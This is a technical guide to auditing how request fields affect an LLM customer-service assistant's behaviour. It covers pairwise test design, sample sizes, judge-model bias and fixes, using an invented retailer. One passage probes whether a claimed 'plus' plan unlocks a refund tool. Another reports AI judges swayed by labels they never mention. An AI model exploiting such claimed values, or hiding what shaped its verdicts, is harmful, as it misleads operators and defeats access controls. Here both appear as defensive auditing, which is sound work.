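A program can handle absent, null and "unknown" values differently, even though people often treat them as equivalent. A common line of Python looks up `locale` and supplies en-GB only if the request doesn't contain the field. If the request sets `locale` to null, the code returns `None`, and the prompt may end up with the sentence "The customer's locale is None". A Go server that stores the value as a plain string would turn absent, null and empty values into an empty string. The team can't know which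 distinctions a program preserves without reading the code or testing each value.

The value "unknown" is text, so it passes a check that only requires text. It can also select a different rule than a missing value would. In LaunchDarkly's software, for instance, a region of "unknown" would match a rule for customers outside Canada, but a missing region doesn't. If the word enters the prompt, the model may use it, as Llama did when it wrote about the kingdom of Unknown.

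Ordinary alternatives should include the values that customers send most often and at least one value for every branch in the code. Variant spellings such as "fr-ca" and "fr_CA" are worth testing if the value goes into the prompt or the code checks for an exact match. For numbers, the team can test the default, both ends of the permitted range and a value on each side of any threshold in the code.

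A request should contain at most one invalid value, because one invalid value can mask another. If the server rejects a request for its invalid `locale`, it never checks the invalid `plan`. The test generator described in *The AETG System* (Cohen, Dalal and colleagues, 1997) follows this rule. When a valid value seems to have no effect, the team should also send a made-up field before concluding anything, to learn whether the server silently ignores field names it doesn't know.

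### Accounts and claimed values

To test access tiers, the team needs real accounts on each tier, set up like a customer's. Writing "plus" in the request could make the shop assistant treat a basic account as a plus customer, but this would test the retailer's mistake along with the plan. Once somebody fixed the mistake, the same test would compare two sets of basic responses without any warning.

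Two accounts on the same plan may differ in age, history, saved settings or any trust signals the provider keeps. If the team tests only one basic and one plus account, it can't tell whether a difference between them comes from the plan. With three of each, it can compare the differences between plans with the differences within each plan. All six accounts should have the same delivery country and an empty history.

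A separate test checks whether a claimed value can override the account's, which it should not. The team logs in with the basic account, sends `plan` as "plus", and looks in the log for the tools that the server offered. If these include a refund tool, the server has a fault. The reverse test, a plus account that claims to be basic, shows whether the server reads the account at all. The team doesn't need to request a refund, and one clear result is enough to report. The team should then send a request without the claim to check whether the server has stored it.

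### Sessions, caches and rollouts

Earlier requests can affect later ones. *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025) tested eight combinations of model, prompt and learning strategy, with a new session and a browser restart for every treatment. A new `session_id` may not be enough if the service has a memory attached to the account. In that case the team has to clear the memory or use a fresh account.

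*Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) points out that assistants increasingly retain names, style and past conversations, so a single-turn test catches only the first appearance of a cue. The audit should therefore include some requests from returning customers rather than always starting afresh.

For the shop assistant, the team could send a first question with fr-CA and a second with en-GB in the same session, then compare the second answer with one from a session that used en-GB throughout. Suppose only the mixed session's answer mentions a service centre. The mention may come from the model's earlier reply, or the server may have stored the Canadian prompt under the session's identifier. To distinguish these, the team can copy the text of the first exchange into a new session and ask the second question again with en-GB. If the answer still mentions the service centre, the text alone is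 enough to cause it. If it doesn't, the server probably stored something besides the text.

Some services also keep a cache of finished answers and return one when the same question comes again. If the cache ignores `locale`, a Canadian customer gets whatever answer a British one got a minute earlier, and a tester who sends en-GB first will find no influence. Repeating a request 40 times would give 40 copies of one answer and make the service look free of randomness. The team should run the main tests with the answer cache off, then test it separately by sending the pair in both orders. (A prompt cache shouldn't affect the content.)

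Staged rollouts can make an otherwise meaningless identifier determine which prompt the model receives. Discord, for example, introduced its chatbot Clyde in 2023 on a small percentage of servers, according to Promptfoo. Software usually stages a rollout by turning an identifier into a number from 0 to 99 and giving the new version to, say, everyone whose number is below 10. Two identifiers chosen at random would then get different versions 18% of the time. A tester who used one session for all the en-GB requests and another for all the fr-CA requests could mistake an effect of the rollout for an effect of locale.

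Using many new identifiers and assigning them to the two locales at random avoids this bias but adds some noise. To look for a rollout, the team can send one question several times under each of 50 identifiers and see whether the answers fall into groups. The chance that none of the 50 gets the new version is 0.5% if it serves 10% of identifiers, and 61% if it serves 1%.

A convenient way to randomise the order of requests is to divide them into blocks that each contain every setting once, then shuffle the order within each block. If the money runs out halfway, each setting will still have had the same number of requests.

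### Choosing outcomes before the first run

Testing 12 fields against six outcomes requires 72 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about three or four of them would look significant by chance even if no field had any effect, so a tester who decides afterwards which outcome matters will almost always have something to report. Before testing, the team should write down one main outcome for each field and its expected direction, and label all other comparisons as exploratory.

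| Outcome | What to record | A trap |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | full refusal, partial answer or request for more detail | counting only stock phrases |
| Tool calls | tools offered, tools called and their arguments | a call that fails looks like no call |
| Serving model | model requested and model used on every attempt | a fallback partway through a task |
| Token counts | input and output separately | text that the provider doesn't count |
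| Answer quality | marks from a grader who can't see the field's value | a grader that is itself sensitive to the locale |
| Filter events | which filter, category and score | a block before the model has run |

Every record should include the serving model, even if no hypothesis involves it. *AgentAssay* (2026) warns that an agent that works on one model may fail badly on another because the two models use different conventions for calling tools.

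An audit needs a separate category for errors. Red Hat's *Test model safety with automated risk assessment* describes a tool in which a judge model sorts answers into complied, rejected, alternative and other. If the server returns an error code, the tool marks the prompt as rejected without using the judge. That is reasonable for a team that only wants to know whether the model produced harmful content. In a parameter audit, it would count errors from an overloaded Canadian server as refusals, so the model would seem more cautious there than it is.

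Software testers also have to determine the correct result for each test, which Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, call the oracle problem. This is easier in a parameter audit, since the team often needs to know only whether an answer should change. The team can mark each question "same" or "different" for each field before it sees any answers. For `locale`, the pressure-cooker question would be "same" and the voltage question "different".

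### Why changing one field at a time is not enough

One way to test fields is to fix a baseline and change one field at a time. Suppose the retailer's team uses a plus account in Britain as its baseline, because plus customers complain most. The team asks harmless questions about stuck lids and counts how many the filter blocks. The percentages are invented.

| Test | `locale` | `plan` | Questions blocked |
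|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | en-GB | plus | 2% |
| Change the locale | fr-CA | plus | 2% |
| Change the plan | en-GB | basic | 2% |
| Never run | fr-CA | basic | 30% |

The team concludes that neither field affects the filter, but the filter does behave differently for basic customers in Canada. More repeats wouldn't reveal this, because none of the three tests combines a basic account with a Canadian locale. If the team had used a basic account as the baseline, it would have found the locale's effect but assumed that plus customers in Canada had the same problem.

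The fourth test makes the interaction measurable. If the effects of the two fields added up, fr-CA with basic would also have a rate of 2%, so the interaction is the remaining 28 points. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to auditing how models treat people with several identities at once, and defines an interaction as a departure from the sum of the separate effects. Many audits use a looser rule and report a combination if it fares worse than either identity alone. Two effects can satisfy that rule without interacting. For example, if fr-CA added 5 points and basic added 10, the total of 15 would be worse than either. Rahul and colleagues built 150 artificial datasets without any interactions, each with 738 combinations to test. The looser rule, with its customary significance test, flagged an average of 66 combinations per dataset, while their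 comparison with the sum flagged 0.09.

With only a few fields, a team can test every combination. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) used two values each for age, gender and one further attribute, which gave eight versions of every prompt. *BiAxisBias* (2026) began with 18 conditions that changed one factor at a time. That design couldn't identify interactions, so the paper also analysed a full grid of 24 conditions (3 × 2 × 2 × 2). The grid required 200 responses per condition from each of seven models, or 33,600 in total.

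### Covering every pair

Testing every combination of values soon becomes impractical, since twelve fields with three values each have 3¹², or 531,441, combinations. Combinatorial interaction testing reduces the number of tests by covering every pair of values but not every larger combination. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes the method as treating user inputs, configuration options and external events as parameters. The method can therefore handle accounts and sessions as well as fields.

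Cohen and colleagues, who worked on telephone software, explain pairwise testing with an example of four parameters that have three values each. There are 81 combinations, and 54 pairs of values from different parameters. Changing one parameter at a time takes nine tests and covers 30 of the pairs. A better choice of nine tests covers all 54. Here is such a set for the shop assistant.

| Test | `locale` | `plan` | Conversation | Client |
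|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | absent | absent | new | website |
| 2 | en-GB | basic | resumed after a minute | website |
| 3 | fr-CA | plus | resumed after an hour | website |
| 4 | absent | basic | resumed after an hour | iPhone |
| 5 | en-GB | plus | new | iPhone |
| 6 | fr-CA | absent | resumed after a minute | iPhone |
| 7 | absent | plus | resumed after a minute | Android |
| 8 | en-GB | absent | resumed after an hour | Android |
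| 9 | fr-CA | basic | new | Android |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of their values. Test 9 pairs fr-CA with basic, so the strict filter will show up there even if nobody suspected it.

A table like this is a covering array, and the number of rows it needs grows very slowly as fields are added. Cohen and colleagues print a 15-row array for 13 three-valued fields, and removing one column leaves an array for 12. Changing one of those 12 fields at a time would take 25 rows and cover only 330 of the 594 pairs of values. Kokkala, Meagher and colleagues (2019), in *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays*, list 14 rows as the minimum for ten three-valued fields, so an array for 12 can have at most one row fewer than 15. Forty three-valued fields need no more than 21 rows.

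Small covering arrays can be hard to find. NIST, the American standards institute, has a free library of them and a program that makes more. But the library's arrays date from 2008 and are often considerably larger than the best known, according to Grömping's *Towards Accessibility of Covering Arrays for Practitioners of Combinatorial Testing*. The standard tables of best known sizes went offline in 2025 after their maintainer retired, according to Grömping's *Implementing uniform covering arrays based on the Colbourn tables* (2026), but copies survive. Using an array that is too large only wastes money on extra tests. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-term fairness of machine-learning systems, gives 12 configurations as enough to cover every pair of ten on-off settings, but six would be enough by the formula that Kokkala and colleagues quote.

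The team may already have tested many pairs without planning to. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to calculate the share of combinations that a set of tests includes. The same calculation on recorded traffic shows which pairs customers send. Pairs that never occur in traffic may still matter, since a new app or a new country can suddenly introduce them.

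### Where pairwise tests fall short

Some pairs of settings can't occur. For example, a request that forces a tool call on Claude Opus 5.5 returns an error. Deleting the row that contains such a pair is a mistake, because a row with 12 fields covers 66 pairs and the other 65 may then go untested. Cohen and colleagues instead give the forbidden pair to the program that builds the array. In their telephone example, which doesn't allow international calls to free numbers, this takes ten tests instead of nine. Grömping describes a related case in which one setting makes others meaningless, such as when a product's basic version lacks a feature that several columns refer to.

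Pairwise tests can also miss effects that need three particular values at once. Three fields with three values each have 27 combinations, and 15 rows can contain at most 15 of them. For example, the effect of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue tier on GPT-6 Astra depends on the user's tier, the model and the organisation's approval.

How often this matters for AI services is uncertain. Kuhn and colleagues collected failures from several kinds of software. In a NASA database, single values triggered 67% of failures, combinations of up to two values triggered 93%, and combinations of up to three triggered 98%. They warn that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% or more of the faults in some systems. These figures come from programs in which a failure usually depends on a few conditions in the code, as it does in the shop's filter rule. A locale that enters the prompt works differently because the model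 processes it together with everything else, and the studies above give no equivalent count for such effects.

A reasonable compromise is to test a few important fields more thoroughly. Cohen and colleagues' method lets the tester include all combinations of values for some fields in an array that covers only pairs of values for the others. For the shop assistant, `locale`, `plan` and the model would be natural choices. With three values each, they need at least 27 rows, which is still manageable.

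### Repeating each row

Ordinary software usually gives the same result every time, so testers can run each combination of parameter values once. With a language model, they need to sample each combination repeatedly because even a yes-or-no answer can vary. *BiAxisBias* reports a control with three identical calls in which the answer varied in 20 of 320 cases, or about 6%.

The number of requests needed depends on the size of the effect. If the filter blocks 30% of questions in test 9, a single request has a 70% chance of missing it. Forty requests would produce about 12 blocks, compared with about one at the usual rate of 2%. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in refusals from 10% to 15%, the team would need about 700 answers on each side of the comparison. Asking many questions is usually better than repeating one many times, provided that every row gets the same questions.

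Suppose the team can send 9,000 requests to test its 12 fields. Spread over 15 rows, that is 600 requests per row. Each value of a field appears in about five rows, so roughly 3,000 requests contribute to the estimate of its average effect. If the team changed one field at a time, it would have 25 rows of 360 requests, and each alternative value would appear in only one row.

A slightly larger table is even better for estimating averages. In a covering array, some pairs of values appear more often than others, so the effects of two fields can get partly mixed up. Grömping describes orthogonal arrays, in which every pair of values appears equally often for any two fields. One of them handles up to 13 three-valued fields in 27 rows, only two more than the one-at-a-time plan needs for 12. Interactions can still distort the averages, making a harmless field appear to have an effect that actually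 comes from an interaction between two others.

The team should therefore use the array to find suspected effects, then test each one in a small experiment. Test 9 has more blocks than the rest, but it differs from each of them in several ways, so the cause could be Android. To test the suspected pair, the team runs all four combinations of en-GB or fr-CA with basic or plus, keeping the conversation and client from test 9. Rahul and colleagues similarly followed a broad sample with a targeted test. Their sample of 10,000 invented people had too little data to test for an interaction between caste and class, but when they compared invented people who were otherwise identical, they found an interaction in 12 of 13 open models.

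## Analysing the results and repairing what they show

Suppose the retailer's team has a set of 280 harmless but delicate questions, such as how to open a stuck pressure cooker or put out burning oil. It wants to know whether any of the shop assistant's twelve fields makes refusals more common. The obvious first step is to compare en-GB with fr-CA, but the team should start by comparing en-GB with itself. (The shop's results from here on are invented, like the shop.)

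### Comparing a setting with itself

In this A/A test, the team sends all 280 questions twice with identical settings. The assistant refuses 28 questions in the first run and 29 in the second, but they are not all the same questions. It refuses 15 in both runs, 13 only in the first and 14 only in the second. The outcome therefore differs for 27 questions, nearly 10% of the total, with no change in settings. A tester who looked at single questions could mistake these differences for effects of a parameter.

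Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test and compares it to weighing the same object twice before trusting a scale. If the second run had produced 60 refusals, the team would have had to look for a cause, such as a model update between the runs, before testing any field. Finding no changed questions would also be suspicious at a temperature of 0.7, because the server might be returning stored answers.

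### How many requests to send

Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. For a rise in refusals from p₁ to p₂, the number of independent requests needed in each setting is

n = [z_α √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The value of z_α depends on how many false alarms the team accepts, and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The value of z_β is 0.84 for 80% power. To detect a rise from 10% to 20%, the team needs

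n = [1.96 × 0.505 + 0.84 × 0.5]² / 0.01 ≈ 199

requests per setting. With only 50 per setting, it would miss this doubling about seven times in ten.

The 5% level applies to one test, and the team is testing twelve fields. If no field has any effect and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46

The Bonferroni correction keeps the overall chance of a false alarm below 5% by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, so each field has to reach a p-value of 0.0042. This raises z_α to 2.87 and the sample to about 350 requests per setting, which is a fairly modest increase.

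### Why ten answers to one question are not ten observations

Asking 35 questions ten times each produces 350 answers, but the repeats add little information because some questions nearly always get a refusal and others almost never do.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found evidence of how strong this pattern can be. He sent 876 harmful prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, with 20 combinations of temperature and random seed. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Refusals made up 83% of answers. The label stayed the same all 20 times for 68% of prompts, compared with the roughly 2.5% expected if every answer had been an independent draw. The prompts whose labels changed were concentrated in certain topics. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and none of the self-harm prompts was unstable by Larsen's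 definition.

The standard correction for repeated answers is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. A ρ of 0 means that one answer gives no information about the next, and a ρ of 1 means that they always agree. The A/A test gives the team an estimate. With a refusal rate of 10.2%, independent answers would disagree on 18.3% of questions, but only 9.6% disagreed, so ρ is 1 − 9.6/18.3, or about 0.5.

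With ten answers per prompt, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5, or 5.5, so the team's 350 answers to 35 questions would give only about as much information as 64 independent ones. If each setting had its own prompts, the team would need 1,925 answers per setting, from about 193 prompts, to match 350 independent answers.

The value of ρ varies between tasks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a mathematics test with 250 questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the shared questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. For one reading test, the standard error tripled.

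Using the same prompts in both settings recovers part of the loss. If a question about burning oil is likely to get a refusal under either locale, that tendency largely cancels when the team subtracts one result from the other. Miller's formula for a paired comparison is

n = (z_α + z_β)² (ω² + σ_A²/K + σ_B²/K) / δ²

where n is the number of prompts, K is the number of answers per prompt in each setting, and δ is the difference to detect. The σ² terms measure how much answers to the same prompt vary. ω² measures how much the effect itself varies from prompt to prompt, and it is smaller when the same prompts cause trouble in both settings. The table assumes a correlation of 0.5 between a prompt's refusal rates in the two settings, and keeps the Bonferroni correction.

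| Answers per prompt in each setting | Prompts needed | Requests per setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 262 |
| 2 | 176 | 352 |
| 5 | 124 | 620 |
| 10 | 107 | 1,070 |

With ten answers per prompt, pairing reduces the number of prompts from 193 to 107. Asking each question once takes the fewest requests, and the team's 280 questions are enough for that. Repeating questions makes sense if good questions are harder to get than requests.

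Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. Miller explains that it changes the behaviour under study and may only move the variation elsewhere. In his example, a model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At a temperature of 0, every chance above one half becomes 1 and the rest become 0. Repeated answers then agree, but the variation between questions has tripled, and asking each question more times can't reduce it.

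The analysis has to match the design. A simple method is to average the answers to each prompt in each setting, take each prompt's difference between settings, and calculate the standard error from those differences. Another is a mixed-effects model, which Haq and Saldías used in their study of dialects and profiles. It gives each prompt its own baseline, so a difficult prompt doesn't count as evidence about the user's identity.

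### When another model marks the answers

Testing twelve fields at two values each, with 280 questions per value, produces 6,720 answers, too many for most teams to read. Teams usually have a judge model label each answer instead, but the judge's errors can be mistaken for an effect of the field.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) gave judge models a written safety policy and records of AI agents' actions. In a test from May 2026, they added irrelevant metadata to the policy, such as version numbers and review committee notes, and had each judge reclassify the same 200 records as safe or unsafe.

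| Judge | Verdicts that changed | Safe to unsafe | Unsafe to safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.5% | 16 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 9 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.5% | 3 | 2 |

The percentages overstate the effect of the metadata because judges' verdicts also vary between identical runs. In the main experiment, GPT-5.4-mini's verdict changed on 6.8% of identical reruns, even at a temperature of 0. The direction of the changes is better evidence, because most were from safe to unsafe, and for every judge except Gemini the imbalance was larger than chance would easily explain. If the retailer's judge instructions said "Canadian edition, reviewed in March" for one locale only, that heading alone could produce a difference between locales.

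Labels on the answers can influence a judge even when its explanation doesn't mention them. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), AI judges chose the better of two answers, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025. The labels were fictitious, but on factual questions, swapping them changed the rate at which GPT-4o picked the first answer by 30 percentage points. GPT-4o never mentioned the dates in its reasons. These judges are older models, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a judge's explanation to show whether a label influenced it.

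The team should hide the tested field from the judge, use the same instructions for both values, and shuffle the answers. Hiding the field may not be enough, because an answer in French or with prices in Canadian dollars reveals the locale. The judge may also be worse at marking one kind of answer.

Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after a change. The comparison then shows the right direction of an effect, but the raw difference is somewhat too small. If the judge recognises 95% of refusals and wrongly marks 2% of other answers as refusals, a true rise of 10 percentage points appears as 9.3. The errors don't cancel if they differ between the two settings. For example, the judge might sometimes mistake a Canadian answer for a refusal because it mentions a service centre, even though it also gives instructions.

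| | en-GB | fr-CA |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals that the judge recognises | 95% | 95% |
| Other answers that it marks as refusals | 2% | 10% |
| Refusal rate that it reports | 11.3% | 18.5% |

The judge reports a gap of 7 points where there is none. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction based on a sample that people have labelled:

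θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the corrected rate, p is the rate the judge reports, q₁ is the share of refusals it recognises, and q₀ is the share of other answers it classifies correctly. With each locale's own error rates, both corrected rates are 10%. With the British error rates for both, the corrected Canadian rate is 17.7%, so the false gap remains and is slightly larger than before the correction.

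*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case where the error was worse than this. Fiedler compared how accurately two models answered biology questions, using the same correction for both, and the better model came out as the worse one with high apparent confidence. The paper recommends checking the judge separately for each model, and the same advice applies to the two values of a field.

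The hand-labelled sample also limits the precision of the result. If people label 200 Canadian answers and 20 of them are refusals, Lee and colleagues' formula gives a margin of about 5 points either way, even if the judge has marked an unlimited number of answers. Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 180 non-refusals. When refusals are rare, the team should spend most of its labelling time on non-refusals, because there are so many of them that even a low false-positive rate produces many errors.

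A second judge is a useful check but doesn't replace people. Larsen's two judges agreed on 89% of answers, but at least one label changed for 32% of Llama's prompts with one judge and 27% with the other.

### What the twelve tests found

The team used the judge for most fields but labelled all 560 `locale` answers by hand. It used basic accounts, new sessions and the same English wording for both locales.

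| | Refused under fr-CA | Answered under fr-CA |
|---|---|---|
| Refused under en-GB | 14 | 15 |
| Answered under en-GB | 45 | 206 |

The assistant refused 29 questions under en-GB and 59 under fr-CA, a rise of 10.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.4 to 16.0). Only the 60 questions with different outcomes are evidence of a difference. The assistant refused 45 of these only under fr-CA and 15 only under en-GB, which gives a p-value of about 0.0001.

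Four of the twelve fields have p-values below 0.05, and how many count as findings depends on the correction.

| Field | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `locale` | 0.0001 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| `Accept-Language` | 0.0044 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| App version | 0.012 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| `session_id` | 0.03 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
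| Eight others | above 0.05 | | | |

Bonferroni accepts only `locale`. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It also accepts `Accept-Language`. Because it gives the same protection against false alarms as Bonferroni, there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni after the tests have been run. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/12 and accepts everything up to the last one that passes. It accepts the app version as well, because it is designed to limit the expected share of false findings rather than the chance of having any.

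*evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that applies either Holm's or the Benjamini–Hochberg method to every comparison in a test, including those that the user might prefer not to report. For the shop, Holm's method suits the main conclusions, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a list of fields to investigate further. The team therefore repeats the tests of the app version and `session_id` with new answers. Only the effect of the app version appears again.

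An entry in the audit report should give enough detail for somebody else to repeat the comparison. The entry for `locale` would give the counts above, the interval, the number of questions, the correction, the dates, the dated model name and the account type. It should also include the A/A result, which shows how much the answers vary when the parameter stays the same. For the fields that the judge marked, the entry should give the judge's version, instructions and error rates. Weng and colleagues propose publishing such details on a "Judge Card", which also records how many of the judge's replies a program couldn't read.

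### From the field to its cause

To find out why `locale` has an effect, the team first compares the resolved configurations of the two settings.

| Component | en-GB, basic | fr-CA, basic |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | British | Canadian |
| Input tokens for the same question | 412 | 436 |
| Tools | catalogue search | catalogue search |
| Model requested and model that answered | small, small | small, small |
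| Temperature | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Filter blocks from | medium | low |

The team can check the log against the token counts. If the Canadian prompt is 24 tokens longer than the British one, the log accounts for the whole difference. If it is only 10 tokens longer, something not in the log has added text. Two components differ, so the team sets them directly on its test copy and runs all four combinations with the same 280 questions. The assistant's other components are the same in every row of the next table.

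| System prompt | Filter blocks from | Refusals | Answers that mention a service centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | medium | 11% | 4% |
| Canadian | medium | 12% | 55% |
| British | low | 20% | 4% |
| Canadian | low | 22% | 49% |

The filter raises the refusal rate by about 10 percentage points with either prompt. The Canadian prompt may add another point, which could be chance, but it causes nearly all the referrals to a service centre. The field's two effects therefore have separate causes, and rewriting the Canadian prompt would barely reduce refusals.

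Changing one component back at a time can be misleading. Suppose the Canadian prompt and the strict filter were each enough to stop an answer. If the team restored only the British prompt, the strict filter would still stop the answer, and if they restored only the medium filter, the Canadian prompt would still stop it. Neither component would appear to have an effect. Adding each one separately to the British configuration would reveal both effects. With only two components, the team can test all four combinations. With six, they can test each component in both directions, then test combinations of any that give conflicting results.

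The team can test a filter that acts on finished answers without generating new ones. They can run it on the same saved text at both thresholds, so only the threshold changes.

If a fallback model answered some requests, comparing its answers with the first model's isn't a fair test, because the fallback received the requests that had triggered a classifier. The team should instead send the whole question set directly to each model. The team can't remove a hidden provider prompt or hold its text fixed, but it can send the provider evidence that the token count or the behaviour changed while the team's own configuration stayed the same.

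### Deciding which findings matter

The most serious fault in the shop involves `plan`, one of the eight fields with no detectable effect on refusals. When the team logged in with a basic account and sent "plus", a refund tool appeared in the log.

| Priority | Finding | Harm | Who sets the field | Documented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A false `plan` value gives a basic customer the refund tool | false refunds | anyone who can write a request | no |
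| 2 | fr-CA blocks more harmless safety questions on the basic plan | no help with a hot or pressurised pan | the website | no |
| 3 | `Accept-Language` chooses the Canadian configuration if `locale` is missing | the same, for fewer customers | the browser | no |
| 4 | The prompt includes the app version | some answers tell customers to update the app instead of helping | the phone app | no |
| None | A real plus account gets order lookup | none | the server | yes |

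If a caller can set the field to a value that gives her more power, she can exploit it deliberately and repeatedly, so the refund fault is urgent even if no customer has used it yet. If the value makes the service worse, it matters whether the affected person can correct it. A customer in Montreal doesn't know that the website sent fr-CA, and changing it would give her British prices.

The number of people affected also depends on how many conversations include a delicate safety question. Suppose the shop has 50,000 conversations a week, 4% of them with basic customers in Canada, and one in 20 of those includes such a question. A rise of 10.7 points then means about 11 extra refusals a week, which may still be too many if one of those customers has an emergency such as a pan fire. Applying the rise to all 2,000 Canadian conversations would wrongly give 214.

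Whether an effect is documented matters less to its ranking than how much harm it does. A lack of documentation suggests that nobody chose the effect, so it deserves investigation. But documenting a harmful effect doesn't fix it. If the manual described the Canadian filter, users still wouldn't get help opening a pressure cooker. If an effect is harmless and useful, documenting it may be the only repair needed.

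### Matching the repair to the cause

The refund tool needs a fix in the server's code. A line in the system prompt telling the model to refund only plus customers would leave the decision to a model that can make mistakes. The server should instead base trust on the account, looking up the customer's plan there and choosing the tools accordingly. The refund program should check the account again before it moves any money.

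The server should eventually reject a `plan` field from customers, along with any field it doesn't recognise. Rejecting `plan` immediately would break the shop, because the website sends it with every request. The team can first make the server ignore the value, which fixes the vulnerability, then log who still sends it, update the website and app, and finally return an error. Checking requests against a list of permitted fields also protects against mass assignment and catches misspelt field names.

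Before removing the Canadian filter rule, the team should ask its owner why it exists. If there was no good reason, the threshold can return to medium. If the reason was a particular danger, a narrower rule may cover it without blocking questions about lids. The fix for `Accept-Language` is to use the delivery country saved in the account when `locale` is missing.

The app version got into the prompt because the template inserted every piece of client metadata. Telling the model to ignore it would add more text and might not work. The template should instead name the few values the model needs. Operational metadata, such as versions, billing codes and session identifiers, should go only to the log.

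That log should record the resolved configuration for every request:

- the version of each prompt, tool list and filter rule
- the model requested and every model that answered
- the sampling settings and filter thresholds
- where each value came from: the request, the account or a default

The last item would have revealed the `Accept-Language` fault without any statistics, because the log would have shown that the locale came from the browser. A version number or a hash is usually enough to identify a prompt, so the log doesn't need another copy of what the customer wrote.

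Some causes lie with the model provider, such as the UTC date that arrives with OpenAI's web search tool. The retailer can't remove that date, but its own code can calculate the delivery date in the customer's time zone and put it in the answer, so the model doesn't have to work it out.

### Testing again after each change

The team should make one repair at a time and rerun the relevant test after each, so that it can tell which repair worked.

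Many of these tests don't need a model. A program can log in to a basic account, send "plus" and check that the resolved tool list has no refund tool. It can also check that an unknown field produces an error and that the app version doesn't appear in the finished prompt. These checks give a definite pass or fail, so they can run every time the code changes.

The filter repair needs a behavioural test. Suppose the team asks the 280 questions again and finds 28 refusals under en-GB and 31 under fr-CA, with 15 questions refused under both. The difference is no longer significant, but a very small test would probably find no significant difference either. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. Here the 95% interval runs from 2.7 percentage points fewer refusals under fr-CA to 4.8 points more. The repair passes if the team decided beforehand to accept a rise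 of less than 5 points, but a limit of 3 points would require more questions.

Kaplan also tested whether the method can detect a known change. He trained two small open models on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. The shop's team can run a similar test by sending a random half of its fr-CA requests through the old filter. If the method works, about half of the original rise should reappear.

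Kaplan found that the model behaved normally when it reasoned before answering, even when three quarters of its training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A repaired service that uses reasoning for only some requests therefore needs testing with reasoning both on and off. Kaplan also found that the change was concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour and would have been hidden by an average over all his questions, so the team should keep refusals, referrals and tool calls separate.

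A repair can also cause a new problem. For example, loosening a filter lets more harmless answers through but may let harmful ones through too. The team should check for this by sending harmful requests before and after the change, if its permission covers such tests. If none of 150 requests gets a harmful answer afterwards, the true rate of harmful answers could still be about 2%.

The model and the provider's hidden text may change even if the retailer does nothing, so the behavioural tests should also run on a schedule. A weekly test at the 5% level will give two or three false alarms a year if nothing changes. Before anyone edits a prompt in response to an alarm, the team should repeat the comparison with new answers and run the A/A test alongside it.
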